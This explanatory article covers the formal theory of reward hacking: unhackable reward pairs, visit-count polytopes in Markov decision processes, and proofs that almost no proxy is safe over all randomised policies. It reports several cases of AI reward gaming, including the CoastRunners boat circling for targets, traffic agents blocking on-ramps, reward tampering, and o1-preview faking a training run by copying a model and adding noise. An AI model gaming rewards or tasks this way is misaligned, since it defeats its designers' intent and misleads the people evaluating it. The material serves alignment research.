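# Unhackable reward pairs and the partial identifiability of reward functions

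## How does a reward function rank an agent's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function assigns a numerical reward to each action the agent might take in each situation. A reward function that expresses exactly what people want is called the true reward. Designers can seldom write one, because most things people want are hard to put into a formula, so they train the agent on a stand-in called the proxy reward.

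Two lines of theory depend on how a reward function ranks everything an agent could do from worst to best. The first concerns optimisation. A pair of reward functions is unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one score while lowering the other. The second concerns learning. Even unlimited data about what someone wants can fit several reward functions, so the true reward is only partially identifiable. In a small enough world, the ranking can be worked out by hand.

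### A world with two states

The standard model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a starting distribution over states, a discount rate and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment is everything in the model except the reward function. Comparing two reward functions means changing the reward function while keeping the environment fixed.

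*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a small environment with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. From either state, action 0 takes the agent to state 0 and action 1 takes it to state 1. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the process runs forever. The discount rate γ is 0.5, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by 0.5^t. This is equivalent to playing a game that has an even chance of ending after each step.

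A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise. The two-state world has four deterministic policies: stay put, switch (always move to the other state), go to 0, and go to 1. It also has infinitely many randomised policies.

The reward function R gives 2 for staying in state 1, 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1, and 0 for the other two moves. A policy's return, J, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Under "go to 1", an agent that starts in state 0 collects 1 and then a stream of 2s, which after discounting adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, for a total of 3. An agent that starts in state 1 collects 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. Each start is equally likely, so the return is the average, 3.5.

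A reward function can also depend on the next state. Averaging over the possible next states gives a reward that depends only on the current state and action, without changing any policy's return.

### Return as a weighted count of visits

Adding up rewards along each possible path gets tedious in anything larger. A better method is to count first and pay later. The visit count F(s,a) of a policy is the discounted expected number of times it takes action a in state s:

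F(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

Many papers call the same object the occupancy measure. The link to return takes four steps, which Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out line by line:

1. By definition, J is the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ), where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t.
2. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so J = Σₜ γᵗ · E(R(sₜ,aₜ)). The discounting keeps the infinite sum finite.
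3. Each expectation is an average over state-action pairs: the probability of being in s and taking a at step t, times R(s,a).
4. Swap the order of the two sums. R(s,a) does not depend on t, so it comes out in front, and what it multiplies is exactly F(s,a).

So J = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a), summed over all state-action pairs. Here are the counts for the two-state world, with the return under R in the last column.

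| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Return under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Every row of counts adds up to 2, because the total is always 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). (Some authors, Milosevic and Scherf among them, multiply the counts by 1−γ so that they add up to 1. This changes nothing of substance.)

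In this formula, the visit counts depend on the environment and the policy, not on the reward, which only sets the weight on each count. Return is therefore linear in the reward, so doubling the reward doubles every return, and adding two rewards adds their returns. For a fixed reward, return is also linear in the visit counts. It is not linear in the action probabilities, which is why the counts are more useful to look at.

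### The shape of everything an agent can do

Not every list of four numbers is a possible set of visit counts. An agent cannot leave state 0 more often than it is there. The exact condition is a bookkeeping rule, one equation per state: the total count at a state equals its starting probability plus γ times the count of all moves that lead into it. For state 0 of the example,

F(0,0) + F(0,1) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (F(0,0) + F(1,0)),

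and state 1 has the mirror image. Add the requirement that no count is negative, and these conditions are not merely necessary but sufficient. Given any numbers that satisfy them, one can recover a policy that produces them by dividing each count by the total for its state. As Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, note, the match between policies and counts is one-to-one whenever every policy visits every state with some probability. The coin toss at the start guarantees that in the two-state world. Where a policy never reaches some state, its behaviour there is irrelevant, and several policies share the same counts.

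A bounded set defined by linear equations and inequalities is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents, such as a triangle or a cube. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| visit counts and |S| independent equations, so the polytope of visit counts has |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. A policy has the same number of free choices, since the |A| probabilities in each state must add up to one.

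With two states and two actions, the set of possible behaviours is two-dimensional, so it can be drawn in the plane. Let x be the count of moves from 0 to 1 and y the count of moves from 1 to 0. The bookkeeping equations then fix the count for staying in 0 at 1 − 2x + y and the count for staying in 1 at 1 + x − 2y. Since no count can be negative, the possible behaviours fill a kite with corners at (0, 0) for "stay put", (0.5, 0) for "go to 1", (1, 1) for "switch" and (0, 0.5) for "go to 0".

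The corners are the four deterministic policies because the visit counts of any policy are a weighted average of the counts of deterministic ones. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves this by starting with a randomised policy and picking a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised one sometimes takes. The proof subtracts the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's counts that leaves no entry negative, which brings at least one entry to zero. The remainder, scaled back up, still satisfies the bookkeeping equations and has less randomness. These steps are repeated until no randomness remains.

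For instance, the policy that tosses a fair coin at every step has a count of 0.5 in all four entries. Halving the counts of "stay put" gives two of these entries and halving the counts of "switch" gives the other two, so the policy sits at (0.5, 0.5), midway between those corners.

The converse also holds. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that no deterministic policy lies strictly between two other points of the set. Counts are never negative, so an average of two lists has a zero only where both lists do. If the counts of two policies average to those of a deterministic policy, both must therefore take its action in every state they reach, and then all three have the same counts. The number of corners grows quickly in larger worlds. Three states and two actions give up to eight corners in a three-dimensional body, and in general there can be |A| to the power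 |S|.

Averaging counts is different from averaging action probabilities. Suppose the agent tosses a coin once, at the start, and then either goes to 0 forever or goes to 1 forever. Its counts are the average of those two corners, (0.25, 0.25). If it tosses a new coin at every step, its counts are (0.5, 0.5). The agent that tosses once has to remember how the coin fell, but a memoryless policy that stays in the current state with probability three quarters has exactly the same counts.

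*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that if two policies differ in only one state, moving in a straight line between their action probabilities also moves the visit counts in a straight line, though the speed along that line varies. For example, "stay put" and "go to 1" differ only in state 0. An agent that flips a fair coin there, and always stays in state 1, ends up two thirds of the way along the edge from "stay put" to "go to 1". All of this assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. If it sees only a partial observation and has no memory, the set of possible visit counts can have curved sides.

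### Numbers, ranking, best policy

On the kite, the return under R is J = 2 + 3x − 4y. Policies with equal return lie on parallel lines, and return rises fastest at right angles to them. A reward function therefore amounts to a direction across the set of possible behaviours, plus a scale and a constant. The formula reduces four reward values to two slopes and a constant, so some different reward functions must give every policy the same return.

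A reward function determines each policy's return, the ranking of all policies by return (the policy ordering), and the policy at the top of that ranking (the optimal policy). People tend to confuse these three things. The returns determine the ranking and the ranking determines the optimal policy, but the returns can't be recovered from the ranking, or the ranking from the optimal policy.

Multiplying R by ten multiplies every return by ten but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In general, the distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart yet rank all policies identically. If a reward is instead scaled down to a tiny positive multiple, it can be arbitrarily close to its own negative, even though the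 two rank policies in opposite orders.

Two rewards can share a best policy and still rank other policies differently. Suppose another reward, R′, pays 2 for any move that ends in state 1, 1 for moving from 1 to 0, and nothing for staying in 0. The returns are 4 for "go to 1", 3 for "switch", 2 for "stay put" and 0.5 for "go to 0". R and R′ agree on the best and worst policies but disagree about the order of the middle two. The difference would never show in an agent that ended training at the optimum, but few agents do. Skalse and colleagues compare whole rankings because they treat training as a search through a series of policies that tends towards higher return, with no assurance of reaching the top.

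It is also much easier to choose a reward function that makes a given policy optimal than one that produces a given ranking of all policies. Because return is linear on a polytope, its maximum is always attained at some corner, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Any policy can be made optimal by giving reward 0 to the actions it uses in each state and −1 to the rest. In the two-state world, this makes a deterministic policy the only optimal one. If a policy uses every action in every state, the reward is zero everywhere and all policies are optimal.

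Rankings are not so obliging. Four policies can stand in 24 strict orders, and Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of them in this world. The kite shows why. Its diagonals cross at (0.25, 0.25), which is halfway from "go to 0" to "go to 1" and a quarter of the way from "stay put" to "switch". Linearity then forces the following on every reward function whatsoever:

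½ J(go to 0) + ½ J(go to 1) = ¾ J(stay put) + ¼ J(switch)

No reward function over states and actions can rank "stay put" and "switch" both above the other two policies, or both below them, which rules out eight orders. The unequal weights rule out four more, such as the order "stay put", "go to 0", "switch", "go to 1" from worst to best.

### The reward that designers write down

The true reward in the two-state world was given by definition. Outside toy examples, designers usually have a goal in mind and train on a quantity they can measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what has become a standard example, the video game CoastRunners. Players race boats around a course, and most people understand the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. The score, however, goes up when the boat hits targets along the route, not when it makes progress. OpenAI's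 researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing.

The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. According to DeepMind (2020), rewarding the targets changed the optimal behaviour from racing to circling. But the score and the designers' preferences can also disagree about policies that are not optimal. Here the score ranks circling above finishing and the designers rank finishing above circling, so an agent that switches from finishing to circling gains proxy return and loses true return. A pair of rewards is hackable if such a switch between policies is possible.

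## When is one reward hackable with respect to another?

Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition. Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with returns J₁ and J₂, an environment and a set of policies Π. The pair is hackable if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If Π contains no such policies, the reward pair is unhackable. A change of policy that doesn't affect the proxy return can still lower the true return, because the definition rules out opposite rankings of two policies but allows ties.

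The rewards R and R′ in the two-state world are a hackable pair, because they rank "stay put" and "switch" in opposite orders. If R is the true reward and R′ the proxy, an agent that changes from "stay put" to "switch" gains a point of proxy return and loses a point of true return.

### What the definition depends on

Whether a pair is hackable depends on the policy set. Without "switch", the other three deterministic policies have the same order under R and R′, so the pair is unhackable on that set.

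Whether one reward is hackable with respect to another also depends on the environment. Suppose the agent always starts in state 1. "Stay put" and "go to 1" now both earn 4 under both rewards, since the agent never leaves state 1. "Switch" earns 0.67 under R and 2.67 under R′, and "go to 0" earns 0 under R and 1 under R′. The two rewards now rank all four deterministic policies in the same order, although neither reward has changed.

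*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition to errors in an agent's model of the environment. The reward stays fixed, and each policy's return is calculated under both the real transition probabilities and the agent's learned model of them. The model is exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under the model but a lower return under the real probabilities. The paper calls any such reversal, whether it comes from rewards or models, a value inversion. A reversal counts however small the difference in return.

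The definition is symmetric in the two rewards, because swapping π and π′ turns the condition for (R₁, R₂) into the condition for (R₂, R₁). Since the worry is about optimising the proxy, Skalse and colleagues considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises. This gives the same definition, because a single step from π to π′ is already such a sequence.

Hackability also doesn't depend on how the agent would get from one policy to the other. The two may be very different, and training may never come near either of them. Hackability therefore means only that hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking" and concede that the definition is arguably too strict.

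### Trivial, equivalent and simplified rewards

Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A reward is trivial on a policy set if it gives every policy in the set the same return, and such a reward can't contradict any other. Two rewards are equivalent on a set if they rank its policies in the same order, ties included, so they can't contradict each other. Skalse and colleagues mainly ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

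The natural candidate is a proxy that is coarser than the true reward but never contradicts it. They call R₂ a simplification of R₁ on a policy set if, for all policies π and π′ in the set,

- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and
- J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′),

and if R₂ ties at least two policies that R₁ does not. A simplification can turn strict preferences into ties, but it can't do the reverse. If it ties everything, it is a trivial simplification.

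The two-state world has a non-trivial example. Suppose a third reward gives 1 for each move from state 0 to state 1, and −1 for each move back. Under this reward, "go to 1" has a return of 0.5, "go to 0" has a return of −0.5, and "stay put" and "switch" both have a return of 0. On the deterministic policies, the third reward is a simplification of R, which ranks them in the same order but without the tie.

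The table shows what each relation allows when the two rewards compare the same two policies.

| True reward | Proxy | Equivalent | Proxy simplifies true reward | Unhackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers one | Prefers the same one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tie | Tie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers one | Tie | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tie | Prefers one | No | No | Yes |
| Prefers one | Prefers the other | No | No | No |

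A blog post summarising the paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* illustrates the idea with two functions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, while tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere. ReLU therefore loses the differences between negative numbers, but whenever it goes up, tanh goes up too. If rewards could be related in this way, designers could safely optimise a proxy that left out much of what people care about.

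Unhackability is not transitive. The third reward in the two-state world is a simplification of both R and R′, so it is unhackable with each of them, yet R and R′ are hackable. More generally, a trivial reward is unhackable with every reward, so if the relation were transitive, no pair would be hackable. A designer who revises a proxy several times and checks each version only against the one before can therefore end up with a final version that is hackable with respect to the first.

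### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot to show how easily a sensible-looking proxy fails. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. Each room has a weight, and the return is the sum of the weights of the cleaned rooms. With weights [1, 2, 3] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 4.

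The pair is hackable exactly when the true weights favour one set of rooms and the proxy weights favour another. The table gives the deciding comparison for each of the paper's four cases.

| True weights | Proxy weights | Sets of rooms | Proxy returns | True returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | Attic vs. kitchen | 1 vs. 0 | 1 vs. 1 | Unhackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Attic vs. bedroom and kitchen | 1 vs. 0 | 1 vs. 2 | Hackable |
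| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic and bedroom vs. kitchen | 2 vs. 1 | 2.5 vs. 2 | Unhackable |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic and bedroom vs. kitchen | 2 vs. 1 | 2.5 vs. 3 | Hackable |

A single reversal proves that a pair is hackable. For each unhackable pair, the table shows the case closest to a reversal, and ruling out the other cases takes a short argument.

The first proxy gives no reward for the kitchen. Whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set contains at least one more room out of the attic and the bedroom. The other set can make up at most one point by including the kitchen, so its true return can equal that of the higher-ranked set but can't exceed it. The second proxy leaves out two rooms, which together are worth more than the one it rewards, so a set it ranks higher can have a lower true return.

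In the third case, the proxy counts each room equally. From worst to best, the true returns of the eight policies are 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. The proxy returns in the same order are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. They never decrease, so the pair is unhackable. The pair becomes hackable once the kitchen's true weight exceeds 2.5, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy still ranks those two rooms higher.

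The third proxy is a simplification of its true reward. The first proxy, which leaves out a room, is not, because the true weights [1, 1, 1] value the attic and the kitchen equally and the proxy weights [1, 1, 0] do not. Leaving out a room does give a simplification if, for example, the true weights are [1, 2, 4] and the proxy weights are [0, 2, 4]. The eight true returns are then all different, running from 0 to 7, and the proxy merges them in neighbouring pairs.

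Skalse and colleagues offer the intuition that a proxy can omit details if together they matter less than any one of the details that remain. This isn't quite enough. Suppose the true weights for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 0.8] and the proxy weights are [1, 1.5, 0]. The kitchen matters less than either of the other rooms, but the proxy ranks the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), which are truly worth more (1.8 against 1.5). The omitted rooms together must be worth no more than the smallest nonzero gap between the proxy returns of two sets of rooms. Skalse and colleagues concede in the appendix that there is no obvious simple rule, and that one has to check that the proxy doesn't reverse the order of any two sets. That takes 28 comparisons for three rooms and more than half a million for ten.

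All of this assumes that the robot is deterministic. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards are equivalent or one is trivial.

### Why every pair of policies counts

In all four cases, cleaning every room earns the highest possible return under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that was sure to learn this would do no harm, whichever proxy it had. The hackable cases matter because a robot may learn to do something else, such as cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen.

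Skalse and colleagues think designers should expect this. They point out that researchers understand the optimisation in deep reinforcement learning poorly, and that its results are often random and suboptimal. An agent can also improve suddenly after its performance seems to have levelled off. Their example is an experiment in which the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, learned to cartwheel and beat earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

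*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) tested flawed proxies in several environments and found that more capable agents typically earned more proxy return and less true return. In some cases, the agent's behaviour shifted past a certain level of capability and the true return dropped sharply. Skalse and colleagues count hacking in five of the nine settings. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence about a proxy, and a definition of hackability that covered only the policies an agent had reached so far would miss hacking that appears later.

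### Accounts that look only at the optimum

Other definitions depend only on what happens when the agent fully optimises the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a proxy as misspecified if its optimal policy earns less true return than the best available policy.

A hackable pair can pass this test, and an unhackable pair can fail it. The proxy [1, 1, 1] passes against the true weights [1, 1.5, 3] because cleaning everything is best under both, yet the pair is hackable. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with [1, 1, 1], but a robot that skips the kitchen gets the highest possible proxy return and a true return of only 2 out of a possible 3. If training settles on that policy, the proxy is misspecified. Unhackability guarantees that increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return, but it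 doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the true optimum.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hackability relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers already have. Under this definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it earns less true return than the base policy.

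One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. The two rise together under normal human driving. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true return fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

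Laidlaw and colleagues want a definition to separate reasonable proxies from rewards that never resembled the goal, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. The definition by Skalse and colleagues doesn't do this, because it counts any non-trivial reward and its negative as a hackable pair. The criticism seems fair if the aim is to describe what goes wrong in practice, but it matters less for knowing when a proxy is safe.

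Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), also study where optimisation ends up. They prove that if a proxy mentions only some of the attributes people care about and optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute is driven to its minimum. In their model, the agent moves resources from the unmentioned attributes to the mentioned ones. The cleaning robot faces no such trade-off, because cleaning the attic takes nothing away from the kitchen.

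A hackable pair can still lead to a good outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that neither hackability nor a shortfall from the optimum determines whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Under the true weights [1, 1.5, 3], a robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom lowers the return from 3 to 2.5, which is still better than having no robot. Marklund et al. therefore propose measuring harm relative to the return people would get if nobody deployed the agent.

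### Tampering with the reward signal

In reward tampering, the agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the computer memory that stores the reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists it separately from specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies the reward as written but violates its intent.

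Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. The corrupted signal is the proxy and the uncorrupted one is the true reward, so if tampering raises the first and lowers the second, the pair is hackable. They find the distinction between tampering and gaming imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering whose effects show up in the state. But if tampering changes the signal without changing the modelled state, the signal is no longer a function of states and actions, and the definition doesn't apply until someone adds the missing variables to the model. One of their examples of hacking, a robot that fooled the reward model by placing itself between a camera and the object it was meant to grasp, is hard to classify as either tampering or gaming.

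People also use "reward hacking" for cheating that may not involve a flawed training reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this task gaming and gives an example from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers asked OpenAI's language model o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, the model had the script copy an existing model and add random noise to imitate training. Task gaming is something an agent does, whatever caused it, whereas hackability is a relation between two rewards that doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained an agent.

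## Why do almost no unhackable pairs exist over all policies?

Some of the cleaning robot's proxies were unhackable because the robot could only pick a set of rooms and clean all of them for certain. If it can also leave the choice to chance, every one of those proxies becomes hackable. The same thing happens in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove this as Theorem 1 of their 2022 paper:

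If a policy set contains an open subset, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it.

A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, any small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set, so the theorem applies to the set of all policies. It doesn't apply to the four deterministic policies of the two-state world, and limited policy sets of that kind can allow unhackable pairs that are neither trivial nor equivalent.

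Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that two rewards can be unhackable over all randomised policies only if one of them is constant. This omits the case where the two rewards are equivalent. For example, a reward and twice that reward are unhackable, even if neither is constant.

### Tossing a coin once

The theorem is easiest to see for non-stationary policies, which can depend on the whole history and not only on the current state. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* gives the argument for this case. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and non-trivial over all such policies.

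1. Some policy is best under both rewards. To find it, take the policies with the highest R₁ return and pick the one among them with the highest R₂ return. Any policy with a still higher R₂ return must have a lower R₁ return, which would make the pair hackable. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both.
2. Now let the agent toss a biased coin once, at the start. With probability λ it follows the best policy forever, and otherwise it follows the worst policy forever. Under each reward, the return of this mixture rises in a straight line from the minimum to the maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1.
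3. Take any other policy π. Exactly one value of λ, call it α, gives the mixture the same R₁ return as π. Exactly one value, β, gives it the same R₂ return as π.
4. If α is less than β, choose a λ between them. The mixture then has a higher R₁ return than π and a lower R₂ return, so the pair is hackable after all. If α is greater than β, the same thing happens with the rewards swapped. So α and β must be equal.

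Every policy therefore sits the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The two-state world shows what goes wrong when α and β differ. Let R be the true reward, and let the proxy be its simplification that is nonzero only for moves between the states. "Go to 1" is best and "go to 0" is worst under both. "Stay put" has a true return of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3.5, so α is 4/7, or about 0.57. Its proxy return is 0 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, so β is 0.5.

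The value λ = 0.55 lies between the two. An agent that follows "go to 1" with probability 0.55 and "go to 0" otherwise has a proxy return of 0.05 and a true return of 1.925. Switching to this policy from "stay put" raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by 0.075. The simplification therefore works only if the agent can't randomize.

Skalse and colleagues say that the argument doesn't apply to ordinary, memoryless policies, because the agent has to remember how the coin fell. But for discounted problems, Borkar found that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with exactly the same visit counts. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) restates the usual way to construct it, which is to divide each state-action visit count by the total for its state. In the example, the counterpart leaves state 0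 with probability 0.29 and state 1 with probability 0.21. It has the same two returns as the coin-tossing agent, because return depends only on visit counts.

This extends the coin argument to all memoryless policies, but not to smaller sets that lack the counterparts, such as the policies within a short distance of some standard policy. Theorem 1 covers those sets too, and Skalse and colleagues need a geometric proof for them.

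### A step that moves the two returns apart

The difference in return between two policies is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times the change in visit count. The bookkeeping equations confine these changes to a space of |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. Each reward, written as a vector, splits into a part inside this space and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't affect any comparison between policies. Let a and b be the parts of R₁ and R₂ inside the space. Karwowski and colleagues call the angle between a and b the projected angle.

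If a is zero, R₁ is trivial, and if b is zero, R₂ is trivial. If b is a positive multiple of a, the two rewards are equivalent. In every other case, scale both vectors to length 1 and subtract:

d = a/|a| − b/|b|

Write θ for the angle between a and b. The product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so

a · d = |a| (1 − cos θ) and b · d = −|b| (1 − cos θ)

Since θ isn't zero, a · d is positive and b · d is negative. Changing the visit counts in the direction d therefore raises the R₁ return and lowers the R₂ return.

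The agent can take such a step if it starts from a policy that takes every action with positive probability. Leaving aside states that no policy can reach, all of this policy's visit counts are positive, and they stay positive after a small enough step. The bookkeeping equations still hold because d lies in the space of possible changes. Any counts that meet these two conditions belong to some policy, so the step leads to a real policy. The starting policy is in the interior of the polytope, which matters because a step from a corner or an edge might lead outside.

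This completes the proof for policy sets specified by visit counts, but designers specify them by action probabilities. A step that is short in visit counts could in principle be long in action probabilities. If an agent may use only policies whose action probabilities are within 0.01 of 0.5, for example, the step is useful only if it ends at a policy still within that range.

Skalse and colleagues rule out the problem with a lemma. They prove that on an open set of policies, the map from policies to visit counts is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. It is one-to-one because dividing each count by the total for its state recovers the policy. Policies and visit counts both have |S|(|A|−1) dimensions, so the map takes open sets to open sets by invariance of domain, a theorem in topology. The division is also continuous wherever every state has a positive count, which gives the same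 result without that theorem. The visit counts of an open set of policies therefore always contain a small ball in the space of visit counts, and a short enough step from the centre stays inside it.

The last part of the theorem extends the result from a small region to the whole policy set. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on even a tiny open set, no direction can raise one return and lower the other, so a and b must be positively proportional. Since a and b do not change across the polytope, the two rewards rank all policies alike.

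The functions ReLU and tanh never rank two inputs in opposite orders, yet they aren't equivalent. This is possible because ReLU is flat in one region and slopes upward in another. But if return is flat in some direction at one point of the polytope, it is flat in that direction everywhere.

Equivalent rewards are a rare exception. Skalse and colleagues show in the STARC paper that two rewards are equivalent exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution can turn one into the other. The last two don't affect the ranking of policies at all. Removing the parts of a reward that those two can change leaves only scaling, so all the rewards equivalent to a given one lie on a single ray from the origin. In two or more dimensions, a ray has zero volume, so a proxy picked at random has no chance of being equivalent to the true reward, and neither does an estimate that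 is slightly off in a random direction. With one state and two actions there is only one dimension, and two non-trivial rewards are then either equivalent or exact opposites.

A step of length s along d raises the R₁ return by s|a| sin(θ/2) and lowers the R₂ return by s|b| sin(θ/2). A proxy at a very small angle to the true reward is therefore still hackable, but a step must be long to lower the true return by much.

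### What randomness does to the cleaning robot

With true weights of [1, 1, 1] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, the proxy [1, 1, 0] was unhackable for a deterministic robot, but it is hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a return of 0.5 on both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5. Even a robot that cleaned the attic one time in a hundred would have a higher proxy return than the kitchen robot.

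Proper simplification also fails over the set of all policies. Suppose the true weights are [1, 2, 4] and the proxy weights are [0, 2, 4]. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A policy that cleans only the bedroom, one time in ten, has a return of 0.2 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

In each case, a tie makes the pair hackable. Suppose the proxy ties two policies, and the true reward ranks one of them, "good", above the other, "bad". Because the proxy isn't trivial, some other policy has a higher or lower proxy return than these two. If it is higher, add a tiny chance of following that policy to "bad". The proxy now ranks "bad" above "good", but the true returns have hardly changed, so the true reward still ranks "good" above "bad". If it is lower, add the tiny chance to "good" instead, with the same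 result. A nontrivial proxy is therefore hackable whenever it ties two policies that differ in true return, however small the difference.

Even a proxy without any extra ties can be hackable. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three options, A, B and C.

| Choice | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

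Both rewards rank A above B and B above C, but the proxy ranks the 40/60 mix of A and C above B, while the true reward ranks it below B. The rewards differ in how good B is compared with A and C. Under the true reward, B is as good as a mix of A and C with a two-thirds chance of A, and under the proxy it is as good as a mix with a one-sixth chance. These probabilities are the α and β of the coin argument, and the two rewards disagree on whether B is better than a mix whenever the mix's chance of A is between one sixth and two thirds.

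The geometric argument gives nearly the same mix without assuming it in advance. In this problem the visit counts are the probabilities of the three options, which always add up to 1, so projecting a reward means subtracting its average. This gives a = (1.33, 0.33, −1.67) and b = (1.83, −0.67, −1.17), which are about 32 degrees apart. The direction d is (−0.19, 0.45, −0.26). Moving along d adds probability to B, taking 42 percent of it from A and 58 percent from C.

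A designer who tested the proxy by comparing every pair of options would find no fault with it, because the fault appears only in comparisons that include gambles.

### Errors in the agent's model of the world

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of Theorem 1 for errors in an agent's learned model of its environment. If a policy set contains an open subset, any two sets of transition probabilities that are neither trivial nor equivalent rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

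The geometric proof above can use a single direction d for both rewards because two rewards in one environment share a polytope of visit counts. It doesn't carry over to two transition models, which produce different polytopes, with the same policy at a different point in each. The coin argument still works for agents with a memory, because the return of the mixture is still linear in λ. But it doesn't extend to memoryless policies, because the memoryless counterpart of the mixture is constructed from visit counts, so a policy that matches the mixture under one transition model generally doesn't match it under the other.

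The 2026 proof treats each return, J₁ and J₂, directly as a function of the policy's action probabilities. The gradient of a return at a policy is the direction in which the return rises fastest, and a small step at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the gradient raises the return.

1. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, because the value of each state comes from solving a system of linear equations. Functions of this kind are rigid, and what they do on a small open region determines what they do everywhere.
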